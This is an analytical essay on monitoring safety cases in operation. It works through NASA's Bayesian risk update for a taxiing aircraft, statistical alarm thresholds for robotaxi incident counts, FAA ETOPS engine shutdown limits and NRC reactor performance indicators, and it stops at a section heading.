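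Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift from operating environment drift, in which the surroundings change but the system does not. More frequent fog would be an example. An operator can reverse practical drift by restoring the old limits, but it can only adapt to the added fog.

They also say that an operator who relaxes a barrier must keep counting its failures against the original requirement. If the safety case requires the neural network to disengage within a certain distance, disengaging later counts as a failure, even if the new operating manual allows it. Without this rule, relaxing a barrier would improve its measured performance.

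### From ten taxi operations to a new accident estimate

All the figures in the calculation are invented for illustration. In 32 flight tests before approval, the perception failover worked 24 times and failed 8. Denney and Pai describe their uncertainty about its true reliability with a Beta(24, 8) distribution, which has a mean of 24/32, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of about 0.075.

The operator then relaxes the barrier and records four failures in ten taxi operations. If the barrier works with probability *p*, the probability of this result is proportional to *p*⁶(1−*p*)⁴. Because the earlier distribution is a beta distribution, Bayes' theorem updates it by adding the six successes and four failures to its parameters. The result is Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42, or about 0.714.

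The estimate has fallen by less than four percentage points, although the barrier failed in 40% of the new operations, because 32 tests outweigh ten operations. This weighting would be reasonable if the barrier were the same, but the operator has changed it, and the tests describe the old version. If the relaxed barrier fails 40% of the time, the estimate will take 64 operations to fall to 0.65. It would be better to give the old tests less weight after a known change.

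Denney and Pai also update their estimate of how often the camera cannot see the markings. The initial estimate is 5% of operations, the mean of Beta(10, 190). They infer that the camera could not see the markings in four of the ten operations, because the barrier could not have failed otherwise. The updated distribution is Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.67%.

With both new values in the risk model, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.5998 to 2.386 in 100,000. The risk ratio, the current estimate divided by the approved one, measures this change and is 1.49 here. Later the operator also permits larger deviations from the centre line and delays emergency braking. With braking now about 96% reliable, the probability reaches about 2.4 in 10,000, 15 times the approved level.

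| | Approved baseline | Neural network disengages later | Emergency braking also starts later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations with invisible markings | 5% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Reliability of the perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.5998 | 2.386 | about 24 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

An operator with 10,000 taxi operations a year in these conditions should expect an overrun about every six years at the approved level, about every four years after the first relaxation, and every five months after both. The operator could not detect the change from six years to four by waiting for overruns.

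The published totals fit a simple model that multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds the results for the two routes. Under this model, about 94% of the baseline risk comes from invisible markings, and the totals imply that emergency braking originally failed about 4 times in 1,000. At 96% reliability it fails 40 times in 1,000, which explains the tenfold jump.

Denney and Pai attribute the ratio of 1.49 to the relaxed failover, but by the same arithmetic, the ratio is about 1.13 if only the failover's reliability changes. Most of the increase comes from the higher estimate for invisible markings. By their own distinction, that change counts as environment drift, which the operator did not cause.

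### Why the risk category did not change

After the first relaxation, the overrun is still in category 4D, and Denney and Pai note that this suggests the change may be acceptably safe. The letter in the category represents probability, and five letters cover everything from frequent to extremely improbable. Each letter therefore spans a wide range, so a 50% increase in probability usually doesn't change it.

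This makes categories useful for approving a system but poor at detecting drift. An operator could relax one barrier after another, approving each change after checking that the category is the same. After four increases of 49% each, the risk would be almost five times the approved level. The risk ratio shows each increase, and Denney and Pai suggest computing it at regular intervals and fitting a straight line whose slope shows how fast the risk is changing.

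A single ratio can still mislead because the NASA software carries only the mean of each estimate through the model, without its uncertainty. The uncertainty in the failover and the markings alone gives the baseline a standard deviation of about 40% of its value, so an apparent rise of 49% is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the baseline. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through the model in later work.

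### A threshold that a healthy barrier violates

Denney and Pai also derive an indicator for the perception failover of at most two failures in ten taxi operations in these conditions. They add one standard deviation to the mean reliability from the tests, 0.75, to get 0.825. Any reliability above this limit would be at least as good as in the tests. Two failures in ten operations give a reliability of 0.80, which is just below the limit.

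The threshold is therefore stricter than the barrier's own test record. If the barrier works exactly 75% of the time and each operation tests it once, the probability of at most two failures is

0.75¹⁰ + 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ + 45 × 0.25² × 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.526.

The barrier would violate the indicator in about 47% of ten-operation windows even if its performance did not change. Even a barrier with a reliability of 0.825 would violate it in about 25% of windows. The indicator also sometimes misses real deterioration, because a barrier whose reliability has fallen to 0.60 still passes about one window in six.

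For the same reason, the four failures in the example are weak evidence that the relaxation did harm. In about 22% of windows, an unchanged barrier would fail at least four times in ten. Staff who investigated every violation would soon learn to ignore them, like the train drivers who cancel a buzzer by reflex. A limit of two failures in ten suits a barrier that works 95% of the time, because such a barrier would exceed the limit in only about 1% of windows.

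### Operations or demands

The failover is needed only when something goes wrong, so its reliability should be the share of those occasions on which it works. The 47% figure instead treats every taxi operation as a test of the failover. Denney and Pai calculate its successes by subtracting failures from operations, so four failures in ten operations become six successes, even if the markings were clearly visible in those six and the failover wasn't needed.

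The updated estimate for invisible markings counts only the four operations with failures as demands. These two steps are inconsistent. If there were only four demands and the barrier failed on all of them, there were no successes to add. If there were ten demands, the markings were invisible in all ten operations.

Either reading can be made consistent. In the table, the corrected totals use the simple model that fits the published ones.

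| Demands in ten operations | Operations with invisible markings | Reliability of the failover | Overruns per 100,000 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.67% | 0.714 | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| Four, all failed | 6.67% | 0.667 | 2.77 | 1.73 |
| Ten, four failed | 9.52% | 0.714 | 3.37 | 2.10 |

Both corrections make the increase larger, so the published ratio understates the risk that these data imply. The error does not affect the method, and engineers can avoid it by logging demands separately.

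It matters more for the indicator. If the markings are invisible in 5% of operations, the failover faces only one demand in 20 operations on average. A failover that never worked would then cause three or more failures in only about 1% of ten-operation windows, so an indicator that counts per operation would almost never detect a useless barrier. Counting per demand instead raises an alarm about a healthy barrier nearly half the time. The operator needs to count demands and wait for many more than ten of them. A hundred demands would take about 2,000 taxi operations in these conditions.

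### The 2023 decision rules

The slides by Denney and colleagues set out what an operator should do with a new estimate, starting with a simpler update rule than the one in the 2024 paper. If an event occurred *m* times in *N* missions or simulation runs, the operator should expect it to occur about *k* × *m*/*N* times in the next *k* missions. The operator rounds this to a whole number and uses it as the threshold. If the new count stays within the threshold, the operator changes nothing. Otherwise, the operator adds the new count to *m* and the number of new missions to *N*, then calculates a new probability and threshold.

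For the failover, 8 failures in 32 tests give an expected 2.5 failures in the next ten tests. With four failures, the new failure rate is 12/42, the same as in the Bayesian calculation. But under the 2023 rule, good results never count, so the estimated failure rate can only rise. A barrier with a constant 25% failure rate would look worse after every unlucky run. The Bayesian method avoids this because it uses every result.

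Another side effect is that each violation loosens the next threshold. After the four failures, the allowance for the next 100 operations rises from 25 to nearly 29. An operator who looked only at the indicators could follow this rule and still drift without limit. Comparing the estimated accident risk with the target level of safety prevents this.

| Change in service | Accident risk has risen but is below the target | Accident risk is above the target |
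|---|---|---|
| Causes and barriers are no worse than assumed | The design is incomplete | The design is unsafe: cease operation |
| Causes are more frequent and barriers are weaker | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Cease operation, reassess, add safeguards or redesign |
| Only the barriers have changed | Improve the weak barriers | Cease operation, reassess, add safeguards or redesign |
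| Only the causes are more frequent | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Reassess, add safeguards or redesign |

In the top row, risk has risen although every part of the model performs as assumed. This means the model leaves out a way the accident can happen, so adjusting the known barriers will not help. The bottom row has no instruction to stop. This is probably an oversight, since passengers face the same danger whether the barriers have weakened or fog has become more frequent.

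For the taxiing aircraft, the outcome of the rules depends entirely on the target. Denney and Pai consider the risk acceptable after the first relaxation but above the target after the second, so the target in these conditions must be between 2.4 and 24 overruns per 100,000 operations. Their illustrative target of one per million is much lower. The approved baseline is already 16 times that target, so an operator with that target would have to stop operations on the first day.

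Denney and Pai account for only some operations taking place on a wet runway at dusk. If 10% do, they permit one overrun per 100,000 such operations. This leaves none of the overall allowance for the other 90% of operations, and the baseline still exceeds this limit by 60%. Denney and Pai nevertheless assume that the baseline meets the target. The assumption is harmless in an illustration, but an operator would have to resolve the contradiction before using the rule with a real aircraft.

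The slides include the note "the goal is insight, not numbers", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that stops operation at a particular number. Some accident probabilities are too small to verify directly, and Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt them. The risk ratio partly avoids this problem. If the original estimate for emergency braking was wrong by a factor of ten, the approved and current risks are both wrong by that factor and their ratio is unaffected, but the comparison with the target is still wrong by a factor of ten. An operator might therefore do better to use thresholds on the ratio, for example investigating at 1.5 and stopping at 5, as long as it also has good reasons to trust the approved level. Denney and Pai intend to explore thresholds of this kind.

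The rules neither set a deadline nor name anyone who must order the stop. Denney and colleagues note that what to update, when and how often still needs to be defined. They separate changes made during a mission from those made between missions, which include changes to the risk estimate. An aircraft could therefore complete a day of taxiing before anyone learned that its risk was above the target. In the 2024 paper, Denney and Pai add that the method would have to fit into aviation organisations' existing safety management systems, with clear roles for everyone involved.

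### What researchers have built

NASA has implemented parts of this in AdvoCATE, its software for writing safety cases. The tool imports data from simulations or external sensors and calculates indicators over many runs. It links each indicator to the event, barrier or claim it concerns and displays it in green or red. A dashboard ranks hazards by risk and barriers by reliability.

The 2023 version can also colour the argument itself, which Denney and colleagues show for an automated visual landing. They offer two rules for passing a warning upwards. Under the strict rule, a claim turns red as soon as any claim below it is red. Under the permissive rule, it turns red only if none of the other claims below it is green. If the lift's light curtain failed but its force limiter still worked, the claim about injuries would turn red under the strict rule. That seems right, because both barriers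 are needed to meet the claim's limit of one injury in a billion closings.

Denney and Pai have also begun to define when an argument and a set of indicators match. Software should be able to extract the indicators from an argument and to build a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Extracting the indicators from that skeleton should recover exactly the original set. A skeleton built from an argument's indicators may contain less than the original argument, because engineers can include reasoning without numbers. A check like this could find a barrier that has a reliability figure in the safety case but no indicator.

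The risk model is incomplete. The calculation covers one set of conditions, and combining it with all the others is future work. Denney and colleagues also plan to model dependencies between barriers, which could matter a great deal for the taxiing aircraft. Heavy rain can hide the markings and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, so multiplying the separate probabilities would underestimate the risk.

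Progress has been slow in connecting design-stage verification, measurements made during operation, and the safety argument. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes measures of confidence that software calculates during a mission, but leaves to future work how these should change the argument between missions. Four years later, the taxiing example updates the risk estimate between missions, but engineers still have to make most changes to the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods used during operation are generally not strongly connected to verification results from the design stage.

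Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, notes that little is known about whether practitioners adopt the existing methods for assessing confidence in safety cases. After interviewing practitioners, he designed a method that uses phrases such as "very high belief" instead of precise probabilities. These phrases can depend on the value of an indicator, so a violation can lower the stated belief in a claim. The method avoids giving a precise figure like 1.49 to a quantity that nobody knows that precisely, but it would also make a gradual drift harder to see.

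Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that real applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce" and that existing frameworks are not specific enough to any one field. They study collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people. Standards for these robots already cover functions such as limiting force, limiting speed and letting a worker guide the arm by hand. Buysse and colleagues use the standards to structure the safety case and look for indicators that engineers can derive from it and measure while the robot works. They also ask how far engineers can monitor, assess and update each part of the case.

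Cobots may be a better place to start than aircraft. A robot arm that repeats a task every 20 seconds makes over 4,000 movements a day, so a factory can measure within days how often the arm exceeds a force limit. Buysse and colleagues also propose adding a digital twin, a computer model that engineers keep matched to the real robot, to cover situations that seldom occur in the factory. The safety case would then need a claim that the twin behaves like the robot, and an indicator to check that claim.

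## Setting a threshold on field counts

When an indicator counts incidents on the road, chance can push the count past the threshold even though the claim is true, causing a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection when the claim is false. Bayesian updating, as in NASA's taxiing example, revises an estimate of the risk but does not limit how often an operator acts on a false alarm.

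In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane mention a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million km. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its fleet, which drives 25 million km a month, stays within this budget. That is slightly less than Waymo's fleet drives, at more than 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week. At the budgeted rate, the company should expect one incident every four months on average.

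### A single check after 100 million km

Let *E* be the exposure in units of 100 million km, which is also the number of incidents the budget allows. If incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *n* incidents is e⁻ᴱ × Eⁿ / n!. At *E* = 1, the probabilities of zero, one and two incidents are 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%. A fleet that exactly meets its budget therefore has an 8% chance of three or more incidents.

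The table shows the options for a company that checks once, after 100 million km.

| Incidents that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm if the budget holds | Chance of an alarm if the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |

None of these thresholds is good, but with more exposure the company can improve both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. After 400 million km, a threshold of eight incidents gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a tripled rate 91% of the time. But driving that far takes 16 months, and by then a fleet with a tripled rate would have had 12 incidents on average.

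### Checking every month

The company will not want to wait that long. Suppose that each month it counts the incidents from the latest four months and raises an alarm if there are at least three. If the fleet exactly meets its budget, each full four-month count has an 8% chance of a false alarm. Because the company repeats the check every month, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 30% in the first year and 87% within five years.

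Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at the results of a trial before it ends. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson explained this problem to doctors. Ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Researchers can bring it back to 5% by requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each look.

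That correction works for a trial because the researchers decide in advance how many times they will check the data, but fleet monitoring has no planned end. An ordinary 5% test repeated indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion" (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

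### An alarm rule for continual checking

The company can instead compare two explanations of its record. Either the fleet meets the budget or its rate is three times as high. Under the tripled rate, the probability of *n* incidents is e⁻³ᴱ × (3E)ⁿ / n!. Dividing this by the probability under the budget leaves a simple score:

3ⁿ × e⁻²ᴱ

The score starts at 1. Every incident triples it, and every 100 million km driven divides it by about 7.4. The company raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. If the incident rate is within the budget, the probability that the company ever raises the alarm is at most 5%, whether it checks the score every month, every day or after every trip.

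To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the budget at fair odds, so that her wealth always equals the score. If the budget holds, she neither gains nor loses on average, however she decides when to stop. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because if it were higher, she could plan to stop at $20 and her expected wealth would exceed $1. The general result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) applies it to counts of events such as crash reports after a software update.

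At *E* = 1, four incidents give a score of 11 and five give 33, so it takes five to trigger the alarm. At *E* = 2 it takes seven. The alarm can go off much sooner if incidents happen early, since three within the first 15 million km are enough.

The true lifetime risk of a false alarm is about 3.5%, which is below 5% because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Ramdas and colleagues call this overshoot and say people often treat it as a minor effect. It is larger here because each incident triples the score.

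An older sequential test by Abraham Wald uses the same ratio but adds a lower limit. When the score falls to that limit, the investigator accepts that the risk is not raised, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes for drug side effects. With common settings (5% false alarms, 90% detection), the robotaxi company would reach the lower limit after about 113 million km without an incident, or less than five months of driving. It should keep monitoring after that, because the next software update could change the rate.

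### Assumptions behind the rule

The 5% guarantee assumes that the budgeted rate is constant, that incidents are independent and that the company learns of all of them. The first assumption is the easiest to relax. If the budget allows more incidents in winter, Lindon and Kallus's version still works as long as *E* is the number of incidents the budget allows so far. Dependent incidents are a bigger problem, because a storm that causes three crashes in one evening multiplies the score by 27.

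A sequential test can give misleading results when the way events are recorded changes over time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of weekly testing in the United States. Researchers expected an older whooping cough vaccine to show a higher risk of seizures than its replacement, but the data showed the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been rising over the years, most likely because clinics had become better at collecting data. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake if it based its crash budget on old records and then installed better sensors.

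Late reports cause the opposite error by making recent months look safer than they were. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reduced the expected number of cases to the share that should already have reached the database. A company can do the same with *E*. It can also add late incidents at the next check without causing extra false alarms, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. Incidents that it counts and later withdraws are harder to handle, since they may already have triggered an alarm.

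### How long detection takes

If the rate has tripled, the fleet averages three incidents per 100 million km, and the natural logarithm of the score grows by 3 × ln 3 − 2, or about 1.30, per 100 million km. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes roughly 3.00 / 1.30 × 100 million = 230 million km and 7 incidents. Allowing for overshoot, the average is nearer 260 million km and 8 incidents, or a little over ten months of driving.

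The rule detects larger increases much faster. Detecting a rate ten times the budget takes about 40 million km, while detecting a rate twice the budget takes more than 1.5 billion km. A rate below 1.8 times the budget may never trigger the alarm.

Lindon and Kallus avoid this by averaging the score over many possible rates, so that the test eventually detects any lasting departure from the budget. But the test then needs more incidents to raise an alarm early on. With one simple choice of weights, it needs seven at *E* = 1 and nine at *E* = 2. The test also responds to a count that is too low, and would signal after about 475 million km without an incident. That may be good news, but the company should check whether its vehicles have stopped reporting.

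A good record can also delay detection. Suppose the fleet drives 300 million km with exactly the three incidents it is allowed, leaving the score at about 0.07. If an update then triples the incident rate, the score has to climb from that low value, and the alarm comes only after about 440 million km more, before counting overshoot. If the fleet had driven a billion km at the allowed rate before the update, the alarm would take over 900 million km.

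Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, study rules for rates that change at an unknown time. A simple one resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a good record cannot push the score down and delay a later alarm. The company then has to give up the lifetime guarantee, because a rule that keeps restarting will give a false alarm sooner or later, and it can only choose how far apart the false alarms should be. With monthly checks and an alarm at 120, they are at least ten years apart on average. A tripled rate takes about 370 million km to detect, again ignoring overshoot, however long the good record was. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that limit the false-alarm rate, rather than the average time between false alarms, often detect changes later.

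The company could also start a new count with each software release, because the rate is most likely to change when the software does. But if it releases software every month, its vehicles drive only 25 million km on each version. Fewer than 2% of releases that tripled the rate would trigger the alarm before the next release replaced them.

### Rare severe harms

Detecting a tripled rate takes about eight incidents, five more than the budget allows over the same distance. That excess may be tolerable for scraped bumpers, but not for deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that no developer should wait for several fatal crashes before correcting a vehicle it suspects is unsafe, and that companies must respond to every incident, including near misses.

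Even a very large fleet has few severe crashes to count. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles (355 million km) without a human driver by March 2026. Its published comparison with human drivers implies three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about 0.85 per 100 million km, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.5. The whole interval is far below the human benchmark of about 14, but it is too wide to show whether the fleet meets a budget of one such crash per 100 million km. The true rate could be well under that budget or more than twice it.

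Field monitoring therefore has to rely mostly on leading indicators. Suppose the robotaxi company has 100 near misses for every incident, so that it expects one near miss per million km. If near misses triple when incidents do, the same rule detects the change after about 2.6 million km, or three days.

The benefit depends entirely on whether the leading indicator predicts harm. A car that doesn't recognise an overturned truck neither brakes nor swerves, so it may record no near misses before it crashes. The company has to test its own indicator and cannot rely on results from other drivers. Waymo's figures imply 156 crashes with any reported injury, about 2% of them serious. The benchmark for human drivers over the same distance is about 860 injury crashes, 6% of them serious. Applying the human percentage to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted nine serious ones instead of three.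 The human injury figure is corrected for unreported crashes and the serious-injury figure is not, but without this correction the gap between the two percentages would be wider.

Here the error happened to be on the safe side, but for another vehicle, minor crashes could understate the danger. Testing whether minor crashes predict severe ones is also slow, because it requires some of the severe crashes that the company is trying to prevent. The company can make progress by testing smaller steps, such as whether near misses predict minor collisions and whether minor collisions predict injuries. It should choose these steps with care, because a count of all collisions includes many very light bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions for which it estimates the impact, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

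### Separate warning and stop thresholds

A false alarm that leads to an investigation takes some staff time, but one that takes the whole fleet off the road is far more expensive. The company could therefore use two thresholds, investigating when the score reaches 5 and stopping the fleet when it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, if a fleet meets its budget, its score has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5. The actual chance is about 14%.

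| Distance driven (million km) | Incidents allowed by the budget | Incidents for a warning | Incidents for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

If the rate has tripled, the warning comes after an average of about 150 million km, or six months. The stop comes about four months later, and about three more incidents occur in between. A warning should therefore lead to restrictions as well as an inquiry, and the company could stop the fleet early if the inquiry finds a dangerous fault.

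Aviation authorities also use several levels. *Safety Performance Measurement*, a set of slides on the international safety management manual for aviation, shows alert lines at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous year's average incident rate. These lines suit frequent events whose monthly rates roughly follow a bell curve, where chance alone crosses the highest line in about one month in 700. The robotaxi fleet averages only 0.25 incidents a month, so the lines are unsuitable for it: two incidents in one month already cross the highest line, and this happens by chance about once in 38 months.

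Thresholds based on last year's average also loosen as a fleet becomes more dangerous, as do those in NASA's 2023 update rule. Regulatory limits can avoid this if they are based on a risk target.

A company with many indicators needs stricter thresholds. With 50 indicators and a 5% chance of a false stop on each, it should expect up to 2.5 false stops even if every claim is true. Ramdas and colleagues show that the average of several such scores obeys the same inequality, even if the scores depend on one another. The company could stop the fleet when the average of all 50 scores reaches 20. However, a single indicator's score would have to reach nearly 1,000 to trigger the stop alone, which takes more than 500 million km at a tripled rate.

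The company has to set all these thresholds before it sees the data, because the limit on false alarms does not hold for thresholds the company changes afterward.

### Can one violation falsify a statistical claim?

A single incident cannot falsify the claim that the fleet stays within its incident budget. Koopman and Kane point out that it may be the one incident the budget allows, and that only the history of the whole fleet can show whether there are too many. The violation occurs when the score crosses its threshold.

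For a claim about a long-run rate, treating a violation as proof that the claim is false is a convention with a known error rate. Some fleets that meet the budget will cross the line by chance, and the share of alarms that are false can be much higher than 5%. Suppose one fleet in ten has triple the budgeted rate and the rest exactly meet the budget. Out of 1,000 fleets, all 100 bad ones eventually reach the stop line, but so do about 31 of the 900 good ones. Nearly a quarter of the stops are therefore false, as are more than half of the warnings.

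The convention is still sensible because the company promised to keep the rate within the budget. After a violation, it should withdraw the claim and have to justify restoring it. A later fall in the score below 20 is not enough, since the score falls with every kilometre the fleet drives without an incident, and even a fleet whose rate has tripled has some months with few incidents. The company would have better grounds if its engineers found and removed a cause, then began a new count for the corrected version.

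A single event can falsify other claims in the same safety case. If the company claims that its cars never enter a level crossing while the barriers are down, one such entry disproves the claim. An incident within the budget can also disprove a supporting claim. If the investigation of one crash shows that the software cannot recognise overturned trucks, the claim that it recognises obstacles on the road is false, even if the score is only 3.

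## Engine shutdown rates and reactor indicators that trigger set actions

Two long-running schemes in the United States prescribe what happens when a measured rate gets too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport, and the limit depends on how often their engines shut down in flight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses indicators such as the rate of unplanned reactor shutdowns to help decide how closely to inspect each plant. Neither scheme is strictly a safety case, because nobody has to tie the measurement to a claim in a structured argument. But in both schemes the regulator specifies what action a measurement triggers, which UL 4600 leaves to each company.

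### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

A US airline needs special permission to fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at the plane's cruising speed on one engine. Flights beyond that distance are called extended operations, or ETOPS. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the limit rose to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

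Permission for long diversions depends on the engine shutdown rate because an aircraft that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other. Suppose a ten-hour flight is always three hours from an airport, and each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. The chance that one engine shuts down is about 1 in 2,500, and the chance that the other then fails within three hours is about 1 in 17,000. If the two events are independent, both happen on about one flight in 42 million. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, both happen on about one flight in 7 million. The risk is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter and can justify a much longer diversion.

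The assumption that engines fail independently is the weak point, because the same maintenance mistake can stop both. The airline rule in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* generally bars an airline from servicing the same critical system on both engines during one maintenance visit. If the airline can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must supervise.

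The same rule sets limits for each airline's own fleet. *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2024), from the repair-station trade association ARSA, reprints a separate rule that sets limits for the world fleet of each airplane-engine combination. Both rules use a 12-month rolling average.

| Longest permitted diversion | World fleet limit, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline limit, per 1,000 engine-hours |
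|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once all operators have made the required corrections | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An airline must report each unplanned shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, investigate the cause and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. If its average shutdown rate exceeds the limit, it must also review its whole operation for systemic errors and common causes. It has 30 days to report the results and any necessary corrections.

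A review is a reasonable response because a small fleet can easily exceed the limit by chance. An airline with ten aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulates 80,000 engine-hours, so its third shutdown in a year passes the 180-minute limit. If its true rate is 0.02, it will have three or more shutdowns in about 22% of years. An airline with three such aircraft passes the limit with a single shutdown.

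The manufacturers of the airplane and the engine report the world fleet's engine shutdown rate every month. They must also send operators service information, such as instructions for replacing a part, to keep the rate within the limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that can require repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval. The order can also cover several causes that are each tolerable but together make the rate too high. Aircraft that lose the approval can still fly, but only on routes within 60 minutes of an airport.

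The FAA has discretion over this last step and no fixed deadline for it. The rolling average also adds a delay. If a fleet usually has 20 shutdowns a year and the limit corresponds to 40, a sudden rise to 60 a year takes six months to push the average over the limit. Reports on individual shutdowns therefore matter more for a sudden fault.

US airlines' twin-engine aircraft flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The limits on this rate gave manufacturers a commercial reason to improve their engines, because a lower rate allowed longer routes. But engines might have improved anyway, so the trend is only weak evidence that the limits worked.

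### Colour bands for reactors

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, after critics called its previous rating system inconsistent and highly subjective. Plant operators report a set of indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors record findings. Each indicator and finding receives a colour, from Green through White and Yellow to Red.

One indicator measures the rate of unplanned scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the reactor. The NRC divides the number of scrams in the last four quarters by the number of hours the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction), then multiplies by 7,000, which is about how many hours a reactor operates in a year at 80% of capacity. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the thresholds and the typical increase in risk for each band.

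| Colour | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Typical increase in the risk of core damage, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Within the normal range |
| White | More than 3 | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 25 | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Analysts found the Yellow and Red thresholds by raising the scram rate in computer models of reactor accidents until the risk of core damage rose by the chosen amount. They based the White threshold on past performance, choosing a value that would leave about 95% of plants in Green. They rejected using the average plus two standard deviations because very poor plants would have loosened the threshold for everyone. For unplanned power changes, however, the original threshold was the average plus one standard deviation.

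A hypothetical plant shows how the scram indicator works. Its reactor is critical for 8,000 hours in every four quarters, and it had no scrams in the year before the table begins.

| Quarter | New scrams | Scrams in four quarters | Rate per 7,000 hours | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | Green |
| April–June | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | Green |
| July–September | 0 | 3 | 2.6 | Green |
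| October–December | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | White |
| January–March | 0 | 2 | 1.75 | Green |

The operator submits the fourth quarter's data around 21 January, up to a year after the first scram. Once the NRC has reviewed and posted the data, the plant moves from Column 1 to Column 2 of the action matrix, the table that sets out the response to each level of performance.

By the end of March the indicator is Green again, only because the two oldest scrams have dropped out of the count. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the change to Green doesn't return the plant to Column 1. If the extra inspection is unfinished, the NRC opens a White finding in place of the indicator and closes it when the inspectors are satisfied. If the plant instead had five more scrams between January and March, its rate would be 6.1, which is Yellow, and the plant would move to Column 3.

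### From extra inspection to a shutdown order

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Any other White result | The operator analyses the causes and the NRC inspects that work |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A wider inspection that also checks how far the problem extends |
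| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The broadest inspection, an outside review of safety culture and an improvement plan |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

More senior officials become involved at each step. A branch chief or division director can handle a plant in Column 2, while the operator of a plant in Column 4 should meet the NRC's commissioners within six months. The agency's executive director must approve any departure by staff from the prescribed range of responses and inform the commissioners, which makes it harder for a regional office to treat a plant leniently without senior officials knowing.

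The colours determine the early steps, but the shutdown order depends on judgement. No scram rate puts a plant in Column 5, the column for unacceptable performance. The NRC's examples of such performance include repeated serious violations and managers who fail to stop known problems from recurring. For a plant in Column 4, the agency must consider ordering a shutdown but doesn't have to order one. The only regulatory action it must take is to issue a letter recording the operator's commitments. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that it has met the letter's conditions, even if all its results are Green by then.

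The NRC can take months to rate an inspection finding. In one of its worked examples, inspectors identify a problem in March, and the agency rates it Yellow near the end of June. The rating applies from 1 January, when an earlier Yellow finding was still open, so the plant is treated as having been in Column 4 since that date, almost six months before the rating.

Some hazards require faster action. Each plant has a fixed limit on coolant leakage and must shut down soon after exceeding it, whatever column the plant is in. The leakage indicator turns White at 50% of that limit and Yellow at 100%. The NRC uses the indicator to decide how closely to watch the operator.

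### What changed in 2025 and 2026

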